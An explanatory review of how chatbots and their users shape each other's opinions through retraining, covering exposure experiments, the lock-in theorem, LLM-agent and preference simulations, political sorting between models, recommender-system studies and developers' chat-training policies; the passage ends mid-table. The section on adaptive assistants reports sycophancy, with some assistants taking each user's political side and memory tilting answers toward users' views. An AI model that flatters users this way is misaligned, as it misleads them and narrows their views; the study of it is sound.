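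| Exposure | What moved | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted writing assistant | Opinion expressed in the post | 0.3 |
| Slanted writing assistant | Attitude reported afterwards | 0.2 |
| AI pictures of financial managers | Later choices of a likely manager | 0.1 |
| Algorithm that overestimated moving dots by 25 points | Later estimates made without help | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Classifier that disagreed about a group of faces | Answer about the same faces | 0.3 |
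| Labels suggested by GPT-4 | Labels for the same quote | 0.25 to 0.7 |

The last range is wide because Schroeder and colleagues report how often at least three, four or five annotators chose a suggested label. Those figures imply that an individual annotator chose the suggested label 30% to 54% of the time without help and 65% to 78% of the time with help. In the dots row, the lower figure covers one block of 30 trials and the upper figure covers five blocks.

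A plausible range for λ is therefore 0.1 to 0.3 for opinions and later judgments, and possibly much higher when people see the model's answer to the question they are about to answer. Even 0.1 to 0.3 may be too high for everyday use, because most of these experiments used a model with a strong slant, and all of them exposed everyone in the treatment group to it. If only a fifth of the people who write about city traffic have asked a chatbot about it, a λ of 0.3 among them averages 0.06 across all writers. But λ could also be higher than in these experiments, because regular users may have many conversations between retraining rounds, and current models are more capable than the ones tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.

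We can't tell from these experiments whether people respond by imitation or by reinforcement. When a model is far more one-sided than its users, both predict that users will move toward it, so a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them. They differ when the model's answers are split exactly as its users' opinions are, because imitation then changes nothing while reinforcement enlarges the majority. None of these experiments tested that case. If people do respond by reinforcement, the writing assistant's influence corresponds to a β of about 0.4 for the posts and 0.2 for attitudes, and the pictures' influence to about 0.15.

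A few results hint at whether people imitate a model or are reinforced by it. People in the study by Jakesch and colleagues accepted more suggestions when the assistant probably shared their view, which does not fit a simple form of imitation in which everyone copies at the same rate. In the face experiment, people changed their first answer 4% of the time when they had no partner, but only 0.3% of the time when the classifier agreed with them. If they had copied the classifier in 30% of cases, the rate should have fallen to about 2.8%. Agreement seems to have made them surer of what they already thought, as reinforcement predicts. Style may well follow a different rule from positions. In the paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues collected, perceived confidence behaved more like imitation along a scale, since hesitant and confident writers moved toward a common level.

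If opinions do respond by reinforcement, the outcome depends mostly on how far people return to their own views between retraining rounds, and the follow-up data needed to measure this is missing. With a β of 0.2, the 60/30/10 population from the earlier calculations settles at 65/28/7 if people return fully, but at 88.5/11.1/0.4 if they return only 30% of the way.

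## What happens in simulations where everyone uses the same model?

The experiments on exposure mostly measured people within a single session, which is far too short to cover several retraining rounds. Simulations can cover hundreds of rounds, but they depend on assumptions about how people respond to an AI system and how much of their own view they keep. Three recent mathematical models, in which people and a shared system change each other, use very different assumptions, so their results differ on whether retraining narrows opinions beyond what exposure alone would do.

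### How confidence can outgrow evidence

Suppose 100 residents and a chatbot are estimating how much a charge on cars would reduce traffic in the city centre. In every round, each makes a new, noisy measurement. The residents tell the chatbot their current estimates, and the chatbot combines these with its own measurements and reports the resulting estimate. The residents then combine that estimate with their own measurements. The lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues covers arrangements of this kind.

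Each belief in their model has two parts, an estimate and a confidence. Confidence is the estimate's precision (one divided by its variance), so someone with ten measurements has ten times the confidence of someone with one. An agent who combines several estimates weights each by its confidence, which is correct if the estimates are independent. A table called the trust matrix records how much each agent trusts every other agent's reported confidence. An agent ignores a report if the entry is 0, accepts it at face value if the entry is 1, and counts ten reported measurements as one if the entry is 0.1.

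The residents do not talk to each other, so only two trust weights matter here. Let a be the weight the chatbot gives each resident's report and b the weight each resident gives the chatbot's. Then, in each round,

resident's confidence = own measurements + b × chatbot's previous confidence

chatbot's confidence = own measurements + a × sum of residents' previous confidence

The error is double counting, because the chatbot's report already includes the residents' earlier reports. If 100 residents each report one measurement and both weights are 0.1, the chatbot counts the 100 measurements as 10, and each resident counts those 10 as 1. Each resident therefore gets back as much apparent evidence as they put in, and then reports it to the chatbot again.

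With N agents including the chatbot, each trip around the loop multiplies the apparent evidence by (N − 1)ab. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this factor is at most 1. If it is above 1, the probability of this is zero. With 101 agents and weights of 0.1, the factor is exactly 1, so larger weights lead to lock-in. The table shows what share of a resident's confidence comes directly from their own measurements, for weights just below, at and just above the threshold.

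| Both trust weights | Factor per trip | Own share after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 49% | 41% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |

At 0.08, the loop is useful. The residents' own share levels off at a third, and each resident's estimate eventually becomes as accurate as one made alone from about eight times as many measurements. At 0.12, their confidence eventually grows by about 20% per round. Because new measurements arrive at a constant rate, they soon make no difference, and measurements from the first five rounds carry about 60% of the weight in the final belief.

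A false belief in this theorem can be very close to the truth. The early errors of 100 residents mostly cancel out, so at a weight of 0.12 the lasting error is typically about 4% of the error in one measurement. The more serious problem is that confidence keeps growing after accuracy has stopped improving. If most early measurements shared a mistake that later ones could have corrected, the residents would keep most of that mistake and be certain of it. A resident who ignored the chatbot and averaged their own measurements would eventually get the right answer.

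The theorem is also less about variety than its name suggests. Everyone in the model measures the same quantity, so they all end up agreeing both below and above the threshold. Below it, the evidence convinces them, while above it they agree too early. Questions of value have no such quantity to measure.

If the weights stay fixed, the factor grows with N, so a chatbot with millions of users could easily cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If the chatbot averaged the residents, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the factor would be b, and lock-in would require residents to trust the chatbot's reported confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also extend the result to weights that differ between people and change slowly. They leave open how the loop would be affected by fact-checking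 or by knowledge that an AI system gains independently of its users.

### A hundred simulated Reddit users

To study opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents' starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. There were four topics:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
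- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether Citizens United, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier

In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, which had read the group's opinions. The agents then updated their own opinions. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

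Within 200 rounds, the agents had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps that averaged about 0.5 and ended clustered tightly around 0.9. Some agents changed sides. On population decline, for instance, some went from warning that a smaller workforce would hurt innovation to arguing that a well-managed decline would benefit later generations. The same pattern appeared across eight runs with different topics and starting distributions.

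The instructions probably account for part of this result. They told the authority to choose the existing belief that best represented its own, so it endorsed a single position where a chatbot might have described several. They told the agents to state their beliefs in fewer than ten words, to take an unambiguous stance, and not to call the issue complex. An agent that had come to see merit on both sides was not allowed to say so, which made agreement near the middle of the scale unlikely.

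The simulation also differs from the loop it represents because the authority read the current opinions in its prompt instead of being retrained on them. It therefore reacted to every shift immediately, while a real developer might take months. The agents received no new evidence that could have reversed these shifts, and Qiu and colleagues say that more realistic simulations should include such evidence. Because the authority always read the group's opinions before answering, the results do not show how far the agents would have converged on the opinions of an authority that never read theirs.

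It is also unclear how well language models stand in for people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), researchers ran the same set-up with two models and got different results. When agents played by Llama mixed with others who disagreed, they left the extremes and mostly drifted toward mild agreement. With Gemma, about half the agents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed through all 100 rounds. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated populations are often much more uniform than real ones, and *More Is Not More* (2026) found that their variety depends heavily on how researchers structure the simulation. Convergence among 100 copies of one small model is therefore weak evidence about 100 people. Qiu and colleagues also looked for narrowing in logs of real ChatGPT conversations,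 with mixed results.

### When tastes follow the output

Most studies of curation assume that users' preferences stay the same while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei, Xie and colleagues, drops that assumption. After each round of curation and retraining, users' preferences shift toward whatever the new model produces. In slightly simplified notation, the two updates are

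p′(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p(x) × H(x)

w′ = (1 − d) × w + d × φ(p′)

In the first equation, p(x) is the share of the model's output that is of type x, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and s is the share of training data that comes from users' picks. H(x) is the share of x among users' picks divided by its share of the output. In the second equation, w describes what users like, φ(p′) is the average character of the new model's output, and d is the fraction of the way that preferences move toward that average each round. Users pick an output with probability proportional to e^(τr), where r measures how well the output matches w and a larger τ means users are choosier.

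In one example, the model can give two answers, one for the charge on cars and one against, with no reference data and many candidates on each menu. The model initially gives both equally often, but users slightly prefer the answer for the charge, 0.55 to 0.45. After five rounds at τ = 5 with fixed preferences, that answer makes up 92% of the output. If preferences instead move a tenth of the way toward the output each round, its share reaches 98.6%, and the gap between users' preferences for the two answers grows from 0.10 to 0.35.

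Drifting preferences can also change which answer wins. Suppose users lean slightly against the charge, by 0.55 to 0.45, but 95% of the first model's answers favor it. If preferences stay fixed, the answer against the charge becomes the more common one after six rounds and eventually replaces the other. If they drift, the first model's slant leads users to favor the charge after two rounds, and the model ends up producing only answers for it.

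Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any type of output can take over completely if the model's output and the users' preferences both start close enough to it. With enough reference data, there is only one possible end state, whatever the starting point. At that end state, w equals φ(p), meaning that users' preferences match the model's average output exactly. A population that began by favoring the charge and one that began by opposing it would therefore finish with identical preferences. The reference data and its share of the training mix determine what those preferences are.

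Like Ferbach and colleagues, the researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs, with a classifier in place of human users. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, the simulated users picked 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those, in some runs mixed with real photographs. When the users initially preferred airplanes and the training data included no real photographs, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the output moved toward cats. With 90% real photographs, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares in both cases.

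With half real photographs, airplanes leveled off at around 50%. This is roughly as expected, because the users almost always picked airplanes, which filled nearly all of the curated half. Narrowing also depended on how choosy the users were. At τ = 1 instead of 5, the classes stayed nearly balanced for all 20 rounds, even without real photographs.

A similar experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, started with users who preferred sports to three other news topics. By the tenth round, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output. The text results were noisier, and GPT-2 did not reproduce an equal mix of topics even when it was trained only on an equal mix.

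The mathematical guarantee of stability depends on a much stricter condition than seems necessary in the experiments. At τ = 5, it applies only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, yet the generator remained stable when they made up a tenth.

However, these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. In the main runs, preferences moved 1% of the way toward the output each round, or about 18% over 20 rounds, so the picking caused most of the narrowing. When the researchers raised the rate to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because the users started with an extreme preference and the generator's balanced output moderated it at first. In the two-answer example, the output became lopsided faster than the users did, and preference drift sped up the takeover. Whether faster-adapting users speed up the narrowing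 therefore depends on whether the users or the output is more one-sided to begin with.

A larger limitation is that the whole population shares a single preference vector. That vector can describe a public that leans 55 to 45, but not a minority that holds firmly to its own view. When Falahati and colleagues gave two groups separate, strong and fixed tastes, both groups' answers could survive if the menus were large enough. Wei and colleagues leave open what happens when several groups' preferences drift at different rates. Wei and colleagues also measured classes of images and news, not opinions, and they programmed the drift in preferences rather than observing it.

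### Does retraining add anything to exposure?

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, all authors use a shared model that never changes. In the second, the developer keeps retraining the shared model on what the authors write. In the third, each author has a personalized model that learns partly from that author and partly from everyone.

Each author has a fixed preferred style and a conformity level λ, which is the weight they give to the model's style over their own. Suppose three authors would naturally write 10%, 50% and 90% of their sentences in a formal register, while the model writes 80% that way. All three have a λ of 0.6, so their final style is 40% their own preference and 60% the model's style. For the personalized models, two thirds of each update comes from the author's own writing and one third from the population's. The table shows the results.

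| | Author A | Author B | Author C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80 points |
| Shared model, never retrained | 52% | 68% | 84% | 32 points |
| Shared model, retrained | 34% | 50% | 66% | 32 points |
| Personalized models, retrained | 23% | 50% | 77% | 53 points |

The gap shrinks to 40% of its original size with or without retraining. Without retraining, the authors cluster around the model's original style. With retraining, they cluster around the average of their own preferences. The retrained model would therefore look better than the other shared model on a measure of how well each represents the authors.

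Personalization keeps the gap at 67% of its original size. In general the remaining fraction is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of each model's update that comes from its own user. At ρ = 0 everyone gets the same model and the fraction is 1 − λ again. At ρ = 1 it is 1, because each model ends up writing exactly as its author prefers.

Retraining can reduce variety when people conform to different degrees. Suppose two authors both prefer 50% formal sentences, one with a conformity of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and both use a fixed model that writes 90% formally. The first ends up at 86% and the second at 54%, a gap of 32 points despite their identical preferences. If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on their writing, the model and both authors settle at 50%. The variety lost in this case came from how much each author relied on the model, since both wanted the same thing.

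The simulations show this effect on a larger scale. Each of the 100 runs followed 100 simulated authors with ten style features for 200 steps, with conformity levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. On a measure based on squared distances, final variety was 0.083 with a fixed model, 0.067 with a retrained one and 0.107 with personalized models. Retraining therefore reduced variety by about a further fifth compared with the fixed model. The difference between the fixed and retrained models disappeared when all authors had the same conformity level, and it grew as the levels varied more.

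The researchers' main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, depends on where two authors' distributions lie as well as how far apart they are, so it showed a small difference between the fixed and the retrained model even when the distances between authors were identical. On that measure, variety began at about 0.175. With retraining, it ended at about 0.057 if the models learned only from the population as a whole, and at 0.171 if each learned only from its own author. Variety dipped below its final level around the fifth step and then partly recovered, so anyone who stopped measuring there would have overestimated the lasting loss.

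The simulations take conformity as given, but Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much people would choose. In their game, authors gain from writing in the model's polished style, lose something by departing from their own, and value being different from other authors. When one author conforms, the others also become less distinctive, but that author has no reason to take their loss into account. Suppose the gain from polish has a weight of 3 and the other two considerations have a weight of 1 each. Self-interested authors then choose a conformity of 0.67, but 0.5 would be best for the group and would make variety, measured by squared distance, 2.25 times as high. This part of the analysis assumes a fixed model and authors who differ from it in unrelated ways.

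### When people stop looking for themselves

Real people may not check things for themselves once a chatbot offers an easy answer, unlike the residents in the lock-in theorem, who keep measuring traffic however confident they become. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates a community whose members decide whether learning something for themselves is worth the effort. Using the AI system takes less effort, but it favors knowledge near the centre of the distribution over unusual knowledge. Members who do learn for themselves also add to public knowledge, which the simulation estimates from the 100 most recent samples.

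Peterson calls the danger knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). The loss is greater when more of the truth lies far from the centre. The limited public memory matters for the same reason that finite samples do in model collapse. A rare idea can easily be absent from the latest 100 samples, and it is absent more often if some of them come from a system that never produces it.

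*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a later economic model with a similar mechanism. In the model, people who work out what to do in their own situation also add a little to the community's general knowledge. Tailored advice from an AI system removes much of their reason to make that effort, so general knowledge can gradually disappear.

People in these simulations may do better if they can go back to learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying can leave a population no better off because copiers depend on someone else doing the learning. Adding an AI system that tracked the population's average did not remove the paradox, but letting people override the system and learn afresh after a copied answer failed did.

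That remedy requires people to notice the failure, which is easier with a bad driving route than with an opinion on car charges.

### What people keep of their own

The three main models differ in what people retain from before they used the AI system, which largely explains why they predict different effects from retraining. The table compares what happens in each model when the system never learns from its users and when it does.

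| Model | What people keep | If the system never learns from them | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in theorem | New measurements, whose weight can shrink toward zero | Everyone converges on the truth | Above the threshold, everyone settles on an early estimate |
| Co-evolving preferences | Nothing permanent | Tastes drift to the first model's mix | One type of output takes over, unless there is enough reference data |
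| Shared writing style | A preferred style with a constant weight | Gaps shrink to 1 − λ of their size | The same gaps, around a different average, if conformity is equal |

In the lock-in theorem and the model of co-evolving preferences, the feedback loop causes the damage. A chatbot that ignored the residents' reports could not feed their own evidence back to them, and an image generator that stayed balanced would gradually make airplane enthusiasts more moderate. In the model of writing style, exposure to the AI's output causes nearly all of the damage.

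An anchor of one's own preserves differences only if it keeps its influence. The residents make new measurements in every round, but above the threshold those measurements soon carry almost no weight. The authors' preferred styles keep a weight of 1 − λ forever, so the gaps between their styles stop shrinking at a certain size. Thejaswi and colleagues assume this permanence, and it may be the least certain part of their model, because people who write in a chatbot's style for years may come to prefer it.

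A small change to the equations, letting authors' preferences shift toward what they write, has a large effect over time. Suppose that each author's preferred style moves 5% of the way toward what they write in every round, that conformity is 0.6, and that writing adjusts quickly. The gap in what two authors write is then always 40% of the gap in what they prefer, so their preferences move 3% closer together in each round. Half of the original difference in preferences is gone after 23 rounds, and eventually all of it disappears.

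Retraining does not change how fast the differences between authors shrink. With a fixed model, all the authors end up writing like the model, and with a retrained one they converge on a common average. Two-thirds personalization slows the decline, so that the differences take 41 rounds to halve, but does not stop it. Only full personalization stops it, and at that point each model is a copy of its author and no longer influences them.

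## Can the loop drive groups apart instead of together?

Simulations in which everyone shares one model leave out competition between models. People can choose among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and many others. If each developer retrains on feedback from its own users, and each model attracts users with different politics, the models' views may diverge and move their users' opinions further apart.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call the self-reinforcing version of this process the centrifugal alignment spiral. It needs three conditions:

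1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Feedback from these audiences makes the models differ, including on questions that nobody rated.
3. The differences are noticeable enough to affect which model people choose next.

### Do people choose chatbots by their politics?

Republicans and Democrats do, to some extent, choose different AI systems. In a companion experiment by the same research group, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later picked one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one, so paying participants for accuracy did not remove it. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate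 of about 77% when participants saw brand names and 65% when they saw neutral labels.

Sorting also shows up in ordinary use. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzed 1.67 million fact-checking requests on X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of the rival bot Perplexity. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

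It is less clear that people respond to what the models write. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who judged models released by late summer 2025 rated Grok's answers to contentious questions as the most left-wing. Republicans already favored Grok at the time, so they may have chosen it for its brand or owner. Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers, which would work against sorting.

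Since then, the models have become easier to tell apart, at least when forced to choose. In October 2026, researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of several hundred US races. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and a GPT model picked Democrats 97% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the test used the developers' programming interfaces and that the consumer apps refused the same question. User feedback may not have caused these differences, because developers also make deliberate choices about political answers.

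### Training on partisan feedback

To isolate the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of the same model on ratings from different simulated audiences. One audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other was the reverse. The ratings came from OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers, each picking one of the survey's options. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer with the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and simulated Republicans followed their own party in the same way.

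They tested the copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs, the two copies picked different options on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. When the researchers withheld a whole area, such as foreign policy, from Qwen's training, its copies still differed on an average of 39.8% of questions in that area. The split carried over to withheld areas less consistently in the other two models.

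These figures come from a deliberately strong contrast. If two equally large parties chose between two models with a 20-point gap, each audience would split only 60/40, not 90/10. Gentler training cut the difference to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Simulated raters from the same party also all had the same preferences. If 55% of Democrats chose one of two options and 45% the other, every simulated Democrat preferred the first, so the 45% had no influence on the party's model.

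A further test used a smaller model, with one run per condition. Raising the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 increased the difference between the copies from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the raters' views were no more extreme. The researchers also tried pooling, which means training several models on feedback from all users instead of training each model on feedback from its own users. With no pooling, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions. The figure fell to 21.3% when a quarter of the feedback came from the whole population, 16.9% at half, 10.0% at three quarters and 3.8% with full pooling. The last 3.8% is probably due to chance, because both copies were then learning from the same population. Pooling works by making the models alike, which can have drawbacks.

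### When choices and training reinforce each other

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start near 0 with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, users choose a model with probability proportional to e^(−c × distance), where distance is the gap between their position and the model's, and c is how much they care about political fit. Each model then updates:

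new position = old position + η × (its users' average feedback − old position) − g × old position

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and g is a pull toward neutrality. The main simulation used c = 4, η = 0.05 and g = 0.01.

The small initial differences grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models or pooled it, the divergence largely disappeared, even though users still chose by political fit.

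A rough calculation from these equations shows where the tipping point lies. While the models are close together, one that is slightly to the right of the others attracts users whose average position is about 0.41c times as far to the right. (The average user is 0.41 from the centre.) At c = 4, its users are about 1.6 times as far out as the model, so their feedback pulls it outward. At c = 2, they are only 0.8 times as far out and pull it back. With the pull toward neutrality included, differences grow if

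0.41c > 1 + g/η

which here means a c above about 2.9. Raising g to 0.05 moves the threshold to 4.9, which fits the simulations, where the stronger pull dampened the divergence at c = 4.

The companion experiment doesn't settle which side of the threshold people are on, because the same gap between the parties could reflect a strong reaction to small differences between the models or a weak reaction to larger ones. The researchers estimated c under two assumptions about how different the models seemed, getting 1.0 or 2.1 for the first task and 2.0 or 4.0 for the paid one. Only 4.0 is above the threshold of 2.9. A habit of returning to the same model can make a borderline case diverge.

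The third condition, that the differences produced by partisan training would lead people to choose differently, remains untested. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blind choice between the two copies as the next experiment. They present the spiral as a plausible mechanism but do not estimate how common it is.

### Do the users move apart too?

The simulated users never change their opinions, so only the model output diverges in the simulated spiral. Whether the opinions people express would also diverge depends on how people respond to a model.

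Suppose that, without any chatbot, 70% of residents without cars and 30% of car owners would support the charge for entering the city centre, and that the groups are equally large. The table shows support in each group once retraining has settled. The values come from the earlier equations for imitation and reinforcement, with λ or β set to 0.5 and people returning to their own views between rounds.

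| | One shared model | A separate model for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% |
| Reinforcement | 70% and 30% | 84% and 16% |

Separate models leave the groups farther apart than a shared model does in both rows. But under imitation they only preserve the original gap, much as personalized models did in the simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues. The gap ends up wider than it would have been without chatbots only if each group has its own model and people respond by reinforcement. The exposure experiments found some hints of reinforcement but could not establish that it occurs.

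Separation can also protect a minority. In the earlier example of two groups wanting opposite answers, a single model eventually served one group perfectly and drove most of the other away. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when such users can move to another service in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. They proved that, for a broad class of updates, each subpopulation uses a single service in every stable outcome. Overall error tends to be lower than with one service, and adding services lowers it further. For opinions, this would mean that a view one chatbot has stopped expressing may survive in another.

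Each model can become useless to people outside its audience. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the overspecialization trap: a model cannot learn about people who never use it, and they never use it because it serves them badly. If at least half of users' choices depend on fixed loyalty rather than quality, a model can fit its own audience perfectly while its error on the whole population is arbitrarily large. In tests on film ratings, census data and product reviews, letting models learn from competitors' predictions narrowed the gap between these two errors, but this works only if the competitors are good enough to learn from.

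### Assistants that adapt to each user

A single chatbot can also give different groups different answers. One cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which training encourages because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking the main question. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not move toward those users' views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with everyone.

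The effect looks much smaller in real accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) studied 160 ChatGPT users in five states shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. They sent political questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing the setting. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary, and the shift, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, is unlikely to change many minds in one conversation.

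Memory could matter more over time because it creates a loop that needs no retraining. A user expresses a view, the chatbot stores it, and the next answer leans toward it. This loop can repeat many times between two rounds of retraining. In the economic model of *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, users who know that an AI system tilts its advice toward what they would like to believe can correct for the tilt, although they still learn less. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for information, so they count their own view twice and it grows stronger.

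If chatbots adapt to individual users, people might sort themselves between chatbots less, because those who already get answers they like have less reason to switch. Törnberg and colleagues found a hint of this trade-off in single training runs. When they told the models each user's party, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of questions and Qwen on only 3–4%, the reverse of their order in the main experiment. But both effects could also occur together, if people pick a chatbot whose answers they like and it then adapts to them.

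### Evidence from recommender systems

Researchers had the same argument about systems that recommend films, products and news. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports simulations in which 100 users chose among items that a system ranked for them. When the system was trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. When it was retrained after every round, the overlap kept growing, both between similar users and between random pairs. Users did not get more out of their choices, and those who benefited least tended to be the most homogenized. Chaney and colleagues suggest that majority domination and niche echo chambers may both come from relying too heavily on what a model currently infers about its users.

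Later work weakened the conclusion that the loop itself is the cause. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that the result depends on how researchers pair users for comparison. Chaney and colleagues paired them by the system's changing estimates of their tastes, and pairing them by their true tastes gave a different result. In one of the simulations in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender trained on evenly sampled data made users more alike than one in a feedback loop did.

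Narrowing can also happen within one person. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item changed after each click or non-click and never reverted on its own. Under most algorithms, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Even random recommendations slowly drove interests to extremes, though a steady supply of new items could prevent this. These extremes result largely from the assumption that interests do not revert. If interest tends to rise when it is above a certain level and fall when it is below it, two people who start on opposite sides of that level can end up at opposite extremes.

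Studies of real platforms have found smaller effects. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) cites an earlier study in which Facebook's ranking of posts reduced users' exposure to opposing views by 15%, and Jiang and colleagues note that users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment during the 2020 US election, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they cut the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. This is good evidence against large, quick effects, but it does not rule out slow ones. Chatbots may also differ from news feeds, because feedback changes what a chatbot writes, not just which existing posts people see.

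### Narrower groups in an unchanged city

Opinions can converge and diverge at the same time, because people may become more like others in their group while the groups move apart. Anwar and colleagues make a similar distinction for recommendations, between how much users differ from one another and how varied each user's choices are.

Suppose there are 50 residents without cars and 50 car owners, and the five positions on city traffic are numbered from 1 (remove all private cars) to 5 (lift every restriction).

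| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents without cars at positions 1 to 5 | 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 | 20, 20, 10, 0, 0 |
| Car owners at positions 1 to 5 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 |
| Whole city at positions 1 to 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Effective number of positions, whole city | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Effective number of positions, each group | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Variance, whole city | 2.00 | 2.00 |
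| Variance within groups | 1.84 | 0.56 |
| Variance between groups | 0.16 | 1.44 |

Each group has lost two of its five positions, and the gap between the groups' averages has tripled from 0.8 to 2.4. The citywide totals have not changed, so no measure calculated from them alone can detect this. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance does detect it, rising from 0.09 to 2.6. Anwar and colleagues use this ratio for individual users to measure filter bubbles.

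The split is informative only if group membership stays fixed. If the rows had instead counted the users of two chatbots, the same change could have occurred without anyone changing their mind, because supporters of restrictions could have moved to one chatbot and opponents to the other.

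## Does the loop run in deployed systems, and has narrowing been observed?

The loop can narrow or widen the range of opinions only if developers train new models on what users write and how they rate answers. The largest developers do this, and their help pages list which data they may use. Outsiders mostly do not know how much of this data the companies use or how strongly it affects the next model.

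### Whose chats and ratings enter training

OpenAI uses conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training by default. People on the Free, Plus and Pro plans can turn this off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI explains elsewhere that these conversations can include the model's answers as well as the user's prompts, so training on them can mean training on model output. Google has a similar setting for its Gemini chatbot, called Keep Activity, which is on by default for users aged 18 or over.

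Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that under terms taking effect on September 25, 2025, Anthropic trains Claude on personal chats unless users opt out. Anthropic's own page, *Is my data used for model training?*, says it does so if users choose to allow it, which suggests that they have to opt in. King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of six companies, including Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, and some offer no way to refuse.

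| | Personal chats | Business accounts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | May release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
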